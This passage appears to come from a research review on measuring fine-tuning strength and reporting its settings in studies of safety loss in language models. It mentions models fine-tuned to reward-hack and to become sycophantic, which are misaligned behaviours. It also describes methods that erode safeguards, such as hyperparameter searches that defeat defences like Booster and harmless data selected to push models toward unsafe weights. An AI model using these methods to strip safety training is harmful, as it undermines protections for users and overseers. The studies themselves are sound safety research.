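Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, modelled forgetting as a function of optimizer steps. The experiments trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for 260 steps, either on an instruction dataset called OpenOrca or on recent news articles. Forgetting was the loss of the tuned model on encyclopedia text, with the original model's predictions as the correct answers. The fitted law is

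forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/S)^β]^ρ

where P is the number of trained parameters, S is the number of steps and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each additional step adds less forgetting than the one before.

A linear function of fine-tuning loss predicted forgetting almost as well as the law based on parameters and steps. It explained 94.5% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles, compared with 96.0% and 97.7% for the law. Larger adapters reached a given loss in fewer steps, but forgetting at that loss was about the same. This supports the view that steps affect forgetting mainly through the loss, though every run used a batch size of 32 and repeated no examples. The linear function also tended to underestimate forgetting for very different adapter sizes and fine-tuning methods.

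Repetition is the clearest example of how two runs could reach the same training loss and still differ. In the memorization example from the discussion of epochs, a one-epoch run that lowers the training loss by 0.6 lowers the loss on new examples by only 0.1 if the dataset has 10 examples, but by 0.4 if it has 100. The drop in training loss therefore overstates how much of the general pattern a model has learned from a very small dataset.

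### Weight change

The usual measure of weight change is the straight-line distance between the original and final weights:

D = √(sum over all weights of (w_S − w₀)²)

Computing it takes one subtraction per weight. For LoRA, the relevant change is the scaled product of the two added matrices.

Two runs can have the same D and behave differently because they moved in different directions. For a small move, the change in any smooth quantity, such as the log-probability of a refusal, is approximately

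change ≈ (length of its gradient) × D × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the move. A run that moves at 60 degrees to the gradient changes the log-probability by half as much as one that follows the gradient exactly, and a run that moves at 90 degrees hardly changes it at all.

A language model has so many weights that most directions in weight space are nearly at right angles to any given direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random move typically has about 1/84,000 of its length along a chosen direction. Gradient noise can therefore add a lot to D with little effect on refusals. This holds only for small moves, since Kim and colleagues destroyed a model's safety by adding enough random noise to its weights.

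Limiting weight movement protects safety to some extent. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested a method called EWC, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier behaviour. Harmful requests to Llama-2-7B succeeded 66.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and 44.8% of the time after fine-tuning on them with EWC.

#### Movement towards unsafe weights

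Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured direction as well as distance. They made a harmful version of a model by training it on unsafe examples, and a safer version by training it to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the original model's weights from each version's weights gave a danger direction and a safety direction. As expected, moving the original model along the danger direction made it less safe, and moving it along the safety direction made it safer.

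They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured its movement along each direction at every step:

projection at step t = (wₜ − w₀) · V / |V|

where V is the danger or safety direction. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the danger projection rose throughout training while the safety projection stayed near zero or fell slightly.

The danger projection was far from proportional to the loss of safety. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the projection first rose from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The projection then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can move some distance before its safety collapses, which fits the late emergence of misalignment in other experiments. The same increase in the projection can therefore accompany a small or a large loss of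 safety, depending on how far the model has already moved.

The projection also grew much more slowly than the number of steps. It ended at about 8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and at about 12 with 50,000. All runs lasted ten epochs at a batch size of 8, so the larger dataset took 62,500 steps instead of 3,750. The safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of more varied data from that of almost 17 times as many steps.

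A stronger test of direction held the number of steps fixed. Wang and colleagues scored each harmless example by how much more one gradient step on it would move the model along the danger direction than along the safety direction. They split Dolly by score into five groups of 1,000 examples and trained Qwen3-8B on each, which takes 1,250 steps. Harmful requests succeeded 71.3% of the time after training on the highest-scoring group and 2.6% after training on the lowest. This difference could not have been detected from step count and learning rate.

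The rising danger projection is weaker evidence about the cause, because almost anything that grows during training will correlate with falling safety. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning may also share changes unrelated to harm, such as learning to imitate a dataset's style. The safety direction is an imperfect control because it came from a different training method. Projections onto directions from several other harmless datasets would show how much of the drift is specific to danger.

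### Output change

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a single next token, it is

KL(original ‖ tuned) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the tuned model's. Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If fine-tuning changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, then

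KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

Swapping the two models gives 0.311, so a KL figure is ambiguous unless its direction is known.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so researchers estimate KL from samples. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that needs only the probabilities the two models assign to each sampled token. If the tuned model writes the answers and r is the original model's probability for a token divided by the tuned model's, the estimate is the average of

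r − ln r − 1

In the example, this is 0.095 for the refusal token and 0.636 for the other token. Their average, weighted 60% and 40%, is 0.311, as it should be.

Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide an important change. If an answer has 50 tokens and only the first token's probabilities changed, a KL of 0.226 for the whole answer becomes 0.0045 per token, even though the refusal rate fell from 90% to 60%.

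#### How well KL predicts forgetting

The best-known evidence for KL comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. The supervised runs varied the learning rate, schedule, number of epochs and batch size (16 to 128). They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on KL(original ‖ tuned), measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

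One experiment compared KL divergence with other measures on a much smaller network, which learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and gradually forgot how to classify clothing.

| Measure | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ tuned) | 96% |
| KL(tuned ‖ original) | 93% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Weight change, largest stretch of any input (spectral norm) | 58% |
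| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

Some runs moved the weights a long way without forgetting, and others forgot after small movements. Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on KL. Many digit labels counted as correct, so they trained the network on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. It then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a three-layer network.

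*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting in other language model experiments. Across two small models, three training methods and three datasets, the correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised training on an instruction-following task gave a KL of 61 and a 26% drop on other tasks. Training on a number puzzle gave a KL about twenty times as high, at 1,255, but a similar drop of 24%.

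A KL penalty during training does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented news lowered its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5. Adding a fairly strong KL penalty raised the score only to 27.6, while LoRA without the penalty kept it at 43.5. The comparison doesn't include the KL each run reached, so it tests the penalty more than it tests KL as a measure of fine-tuning strength.

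#### KL and safety

None of Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks measured refusals, but KL has also tracked safety in other work. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics at several learning rates, for one or two epochs, with and without LoRA. Safety scores fell as the KL per token grew, and larger models lost less safety at the same KL. At a KL of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness collapsed in all five models.

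The prompts used to measure KL also matter. *DataShield* (2026) compares models trained on 1,000 harmless examples that its method rated high-risk or low-risk for safety, and measures KL on harmful requests. The low-risk examples left the model very close to the original on those requests. KL on harmful requests should be more sensitive to lost refusals than KL on the training task, but it is also close to a measure of the outcome it is meant to predict.

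A theorem in *TMS* (2026) helps explain why a large KL need not mean a large change in behaviour. For any score between 0 and 1, fine-tuning changes the average score by at most the average of √(2 × KL), where KL is computed over whole answers with the tuned model as the first argument. In the two-token example, the limit is 0.79 and the refusal rate changed by 0.3. For a 100-token answer with a KL of 0.3 per token, the total KL is 30 and the limit is 7.7, which is uninformative because no such score can change by more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees similar behaviour on the tested prompts only when the KL is very small.

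### Cost, access and comparability

| Measure | Cost | Without access to weights | Comparable across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | One pass over the training data | If the service reports it | Poor |
| Weight distance | One subtraction per weight | No | Same unit, but ignores direction |
| Danger projection | Extra training runs to find the directions | No | Partly, for one original model |
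| KL divergence | Sampled answers and a pass through both models | If the service gives token probabilities | Partly, on fixed prompts |

Losses are hard to compare across datasets because some text is harder to predict. The relationship between loss and forgetting also varies. In Kalajdzievski's fits, each 0.1 drop in loss was associated with 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 more on news. Weight distance has the same unit on every dataset, but weight changes of the same size usually point in different directions on different datasets.

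KL is easier to compare across tuned models when it is measured on a fixed set of prompts, because every model answers the same questions. Much of the twentyfold range in *Retaining by Doing* may come from measuring each model on its own training task, where answers differ in length and difficulty. Fixed prompts would remove that problem, though they could miss changes on topics they don't cover.

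When a service returns only text, a researcher can still count how often the tuned and original models give the same answer. This can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama for 200 steps, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model chose the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions.

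### Does matching runs on an outcome hide the effect?

Comparing batch sizes by training each model to the same loss or KL can remove the effect under study, because loss and KL are themselves results of training. Suppose small batches make a model more harmful by moving it further from the original. Runs matched on KL might then show no difference in harmfulness, even though one epoch with a small batch would still produce a more harmful model than one epoch with a large batch.

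Shenfeld and colleagues' results show that a comparison of forgetting between training methods depends on what is matched. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had forgotten more. Their internal representations had a similarity of 0.56 to the original model's, compared with 0.94 after reinforcement learning. But in the small network, forgetting had the same relationship to KL under both methods, so matching on KL would have nearly eliminated the difference in forgetting. Matching on accuracy shows that the training method affects forgetting, while matching on KL tests whether it has any effect beyond the change in outputs.

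The 29-schedule experiment has the same limitation. It tested whether a schedule could improve alignment without raising the loss, and comparing schedules at matched loss suits that question. But schedules that reached a lower loss tended to produce worse alignment, so the negative result doesn't mean that the choice of schedule is harmless.

Matching runs on training loss can also create a difference unrelated to batch size. On a small dataset, a large-batch run may need several more epochs to reach the same loss as a small-batch run. By then it may have memorized more of the examples and learned less of what they share. The repetition alone could then cause a gap in misalignment between the two models.

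## What should an experiment report and hold fixed?

The epoch count alone doesn't determine the number of optimizer steps, which also depends on the dataset size and the effective batch size. A paper can easily omit either of these or report it ambiguously, so two runs with the same reported settings may differ severalfold in how strongly they trained the model.

### Three method sections

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, fine-tuned two hosted models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each run used 1,000 harmless examples of one task, such as translation or programming. The hosted models trained for five epochs at a batch size of 16, and Llama for one epoch at a batch size of 2 because the team had limited computing power. Llama trained for a fifth as many epochs, but without gradient accumulation it took 500 steps, about 1.6 times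 the hosted models' 315. With four accumulation passes per step, it would have taken 125.

The step counts matter because the paper compares the safeguards of hosted and open models. After training on code, GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of harmful programming requests, up from 12%. Gemini's rate rose from 8% to 16% and Llama's from 39% to 90%. Llama's larger increase may be due to weaker safeguards, but its training was also different. The method section gives a learning rate only for Llama, so a reader can't compare the summed learning rates either.

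Jan and colleagues also tested whether adding 200 safety examples to the 1,000 task examples protects a model. At the same number of epochs, the added examples raise the step count from 315 to 375 for the hosted models and from 500 to 600 for Llama. Replacing 200 task examples with the safety examples would have kept the step count fixed, but the model would have been trained on fewer task examples.

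The uncertainty is larger in the second case. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to have a flaw, such as reward hacking (exploiting weaknesses in how a task is graded). They then trained the models to behave more consistently and measured whether the flaw grew or shrank. One appendix lists about 1,000 examples, five epochs and "batch size 1-2" for the reward-hacking models. A table in another appendix lists three epochs and a batch size of 2 with eight accumulation passes, for an effective batch size of 16.

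| Reading | Epochs | Effective B | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appendix, batch size 1 | 5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| First appendix, batch size 2 | 5 | 2 | 2,500 |
| First appendix, with eight accumulation passes | 5 | 16 | 315 |
| Second appendix | 3 | 16 | 189 |

Even if the batch size per pass was 2, the number of optimizer steps could be 189 or 2,500, a thirteenfold difference. For emergent misalignment, one appendix lists two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the other lists three epochs at 10⁻⁴. With the same batch size and type of schedule, the learning rates summed over all steps differ by a factor of 15. The appendices may describe different phases, since Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model once to create the flaw and again for consistency. Their published code may resolve the discrepancy.

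Africa and Mani's main comparison still holds despite this uncertainty because it measures each model before and after consistency training. The uncertainty matters more for their explanation of the results. Reward hacking usually decreased, while sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, usually increased. They suggest that sycophancy is a more coherent behaviour. But the sycophantic models had trained on only about 20 examples for ten epochs at a batch size of 1, or about 200 steps. If the reward-hacking models took 2,500 steps on 1,000 examples, differences in the original training could also have affected how the flaws responded to consistency training.

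*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes its training much more clearly. The standard run uses 1,000 examples, a batch size of 4, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 300 optimizer steps, which is 1.2 epochs. The paper numbers checkpoints by optimizer step and states which runs continued to 1,000 steps. For a separate measurement of the weights at step 25, it reports that the run was planned for 250 steps. If the learning rate decays, a reader needs that planned length to work out the rate at step 25.

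They also avoided the problem of added data in one experiment. It tested how safety changes with the share of training examples that the original model tended to refuse, even though the requests were harmless. They raised that share from 10% to 100% but kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and trained for 1,000 steps each time, so extra steps can't explain the change in safety. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase rose from 11% to 94%.

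### What a hosted service leaves unknown

Researchers who use a company's fine-tuning service may not choose the settings themselves. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference, the batch size, number of epochs and learning-rate multiplier all default to "auto". Users can instead set a batch size from 1 to 256 and train for 1 to 50 epochs. With 100 examples, these ranges allow anywhere from 1 to 5,000 steps. The automatic choices probably vary much less, but readers can't tell what they were if a paper reports only "default settings".

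After a supervised fine-tuning run, the job record includes the three settings, each as a number or "auto", along with the random seed and the number of billable training tokens. If the record gives numbers, the researcher can estimate the step count. If it shows "auto" instead, dividing the billable tokens by the tokens in the dataset should give a rough epoch count, but not the batch size.

The record has no field for the base learning rate, the optimizer or the schedule. Because the researcher doesn't know the base rate that the learning rate multiplier scales, they can use the multiplier to tell that one job had a lower rate than another on the same model, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, but not to calculate a summed learning rate to compare with a run on an open model.

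Researchers also have little time left to rerun old experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. It scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues used, for October 23, 2026. If nobody saved the settings of a hosted run, it may no longer be possible to repeat it.

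### Which quantity should two runs share?

Researchers comparing batch sizes must decide what to hold equal, even if they report every setting. For instance, a run on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 8, three epochs and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ takes 375 steps. The table shows five ways to choose a run at a batch size of 64 to compare with it.

| Held equal | Run at B = 64 | Question it answers | What it leaves mixed together |
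|---|---|---|---|
| Examples seen | 3 epochs, 48 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | What happens if a user changes only the batch-size setting? | Batch size, step count and summed learning rate |
| Steps | 375 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 23 epochs | Does averaging over more examples matter when the number of updates is the same? | Batch size and repetition, or batch size and the amount of new data |
| Summed learning rate | 3 epochs, 48 steps at 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Does batch size matter when the ceiling on weight movement is the same? | Batch size, step length and the distance actually moved |
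| Training loss | As many steps as it takes | Do models that fit the data equally well behave differently elsewhere? | Batch size, repetition and step count |
| Tuning effort | Learning rate from a separate search | Which batch size works best when tuned? | Batch size and every setting the search changed |

An experiment that holds the number of examples equal can answer a practical question, such as whether users with small GPUs face a greater risk. It doesn't show what causes the risk, and Qi and colleagues' batch-size test had this problem.

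Equal steps come closer to isolating the batch size, but no experiment can change it alone. When every batch is full,

N × E = B × S

so an eightfold increase in B at the same S requires eight times as many epochs, eight times as many examples or some combination. A researcher can run both versions, one that repeats the original data and one that uses new examples of the same kind. If both differ from the small-batch run in the same direction, batch size becomes a more likely explanation than repetition or variety.

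We often learn more from two controls than from either alone. Suppose small batches do more harm than large ones when runs see the same number of examples. If the difference disappears when runs instead take the same number of steps at the same learning rate, the number of steps is the most likely cause. If the difference persists, gradient noise is still a possible cause, as are the effects of repetition or new data.

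Matching the summed learning rate here means using the linear rule, which may make the large-batch run unstable. A researcher who expects noise to dominate could instead use the square-root rule's rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Matching runs by training loss is hardest to justify when their datasets differ. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on the same 1,000 instructions with different answers, keeping the batch size, learning rate and number of steps (300) the same. Training loss was 1.155 with the original, varied answers and 0.019 when every answer was one fixed refusal. The second model had memorized a single sentence, and it refused all 200 ordinary requests in a separate test. Stopping its training at a loss of 1.155 would have made the losses equal without making the runs usefully comparable.

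Tuning hyperparameters separately for each condition shows the best result each can reach. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful fine-tuning on 64 and 3,000 examples this way, with 70 trials for each dataset size. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the strongest runs scored about 0.63 with 64 examples and about 0.7 with 3,000. More data therefore allowed somewhat more harmful models, but the best runs may have differed in length and learning rate, so the result can't show what the extra examples would contribute with the number of steps held fixed.

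### A design for 100 and 1,000 examples

Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 examples, with one epoch and a batch size of 10, also increases the step count from 10 to 100. The following runs can separate dataset size, repetition and step count as far as the equation allows.

| N | B | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
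| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

All the batches are full, so short last batches don't complicate the counts. With the same learning rate throughout, the runs allow these comparisons:

| Question | Runs to compare | Does batch size change too? |
|---|---|---|
| Do repeated examples work as well as new ones? | 100 steps: 100 examples for 10 epochs, or 1,000 for 1 | No |
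| Does variety still matter in a longer run? | 1,000 steps: 100 examples for 100 epochs, or 1,000 for 10 | No |
| Do more steps matter without repetition? | One epoch on 100 examples: 10 steps or 100 | Yes, from 10 to 1 |
| Is the effect of steps similar with more data? | One epoch on 1,000 examples: 10 steps or 100 | Yes, from 100 to 10 |
| Does a larger dataset matter without repetition? | One epoch of 100 steps: 100 examples or 1,000 | Yes, from 1 to 10 |

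The first comparison is the most informative because only repetition differs. Kopiczko and colleagues used the same design for reasoning data.

The 100-step runs also have ten times the summed learning rate of the 10-step runs. Repeating the 100-step runs at a tenth of the learning rate would make the sums equal and test whether the number of steps has an effect of its own.

If the learning rate is constant from the first step, this design needs only four training runs per seed, for a total of 2,110 steps. A checkpoint at step 10 is then identical to the final model of a run that stops there, so the five rows with a batch size of 10 need only two runs, one for each dataset, with checkpoints at steps 10, 100 and 1,000. The other two rows need one run each. With a decaying learning rate, every row would need its own run with a complete schedule.

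The 100 examples should be a random subset of the 1,000, and each seed should draw a new subset. Otherwise, the effect of an unusual subset could be mistaken for an effect of dataset size. Several seeds are necessary anyway because results can vary a lot between runs. In Africa and Mani's experiments, one consistency method reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation across models and seeds was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly a fifth of the runs.

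Existing results suggest the design might find that variety in the training examples matters at similar step counts. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 300 steps on 1,000 examples and reached an average harmfulness score of 2.82 out of 5. When they trained the same model for 250 steps on 100 examples, the highest score was 2.03. The original model had refused 88% of the requests in the smaller dataset and 34% in the larger one. In their other tests, more initial refusal led to more harm, so refusal rates alone would predict a higher score for the smaller dataset. However, they selected the two datasets differently, and the smaller experiment used one seed.

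### Fixed settings or a sweep?

The designs above fix most settings so that a difference in results has few possible causes. But a result at one learning rate and step count may not hold at others. This matters most for claims that a defence resists fine-tuning, because the defence might only slow the model's learning at the chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues recount an earlier review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. A step count is a poor measure of resistance unless the learning rate is reported with it.

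Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search for settings that defeat a safeguard. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, they ran 40 trials that varied the learning rate, schedule, prompt format and step limit, as well as the adapter size for LoRA. They then chose the most harmful result among the trials that lowered a general capability score by no more than 10%. All 21 models they tested scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one method.

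Their test of weaker training shows how a fixed setting can make a defence look more effective than it is. They limited runs to 64 steps, made only 2% of the examples harmful and tuned a defence called Booster against the strongest run they could find under those limits. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. When they removed the limits and searched again, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 in every combination of model and defence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from extra steps, because the share of harmful data changed too.

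A sweep's results still depend on what it holds fixed. TamperBench used 1,350 examples and a batch size of 16 per device throughout, so it didn't measure the effect of batch size. Its settings list one epoch, or 85 steps on one device, but also step limits of up to 1,024. The training code is based on Hugging Face's Trainer, where a step limit overrides the epoch count, so the longest runs probably made about 12 passes over the data. Longer trials therefore had more repetition as well as more steps.

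The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Eight fine-tuning methods on 21 models with 40 trials each come to 6,720 runs, and each fine-tuned model must then be tested for safety and capability. If every run took 20 minutes, as Africa and Mani report for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their hardware, training alone would take about 93 days one run at a time. Hossain and colleagues used fewer trials and methods on larger models, running 30 trials with two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model and with one method on a 70-billion-parameter model. They didn't tune a ninth method, which changes the model's inputs instead of its weights, because each run needed seven to eight times as much compute. Its weaker results on larger models may partly reflect the lack of tuning.

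Choosing the best of many trials also exaggerates the result. If the scores of 40 identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would be about 0.04 above the average by chance. Most of this bias should cancel in comparisons between models that get the same number of trials, but it still inflates the absolute scores. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds and reporting those scores would remove the bias.

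A full search makes sense for a claim about the worst case, but a small grid is usually enough for a claim about what caused a difference. Testing every combination of two batch sizes, three learning rates and two step counts with three seeds takes 36 runs. This would show whether the difference disappears or reverses at other settings, as the ranking of LoRA variants did in Lee and Lee's experiments.

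### A reporting list

Reporting results from several checkpoints is worth the extra testing because the final score may not reflect earlier changes. In one of Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance rose early in training and had largely receded by step 300. Testing only one checkpoint could have shown either a serious loss of safety or very little change, depending on which one was tested. Each checkpoint also needs a test on ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.

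The list below fills in the details for an invented run. Most papers could fit it in an appendix.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset size N | 1,000 examples |
| Tokens | 300,000 in the dataset, of which 200,000 count toward the loss |
| Effective batch size B | 8 (2 per device × 1 device × 4 accumulation passes) |
| Optimizer steps S | 375, from the training log; 3 epochs |
| Learning rate and schedule | Peak of 10⁻⁴, no warm-up, linear decay to zero; sum of 0.019 |
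| Adam's settings | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸, no weight decay |
| Packing and loss averaging | No packing; average over all output tokens in a batch |
| Seeds | Five, with the result of each |
| Final loss | Finished model's loss on the whole training set and on 200 unseen examples |
| Checkpoints | Safety and capability scores at steps 0, 10, 40, 125 and 375 |
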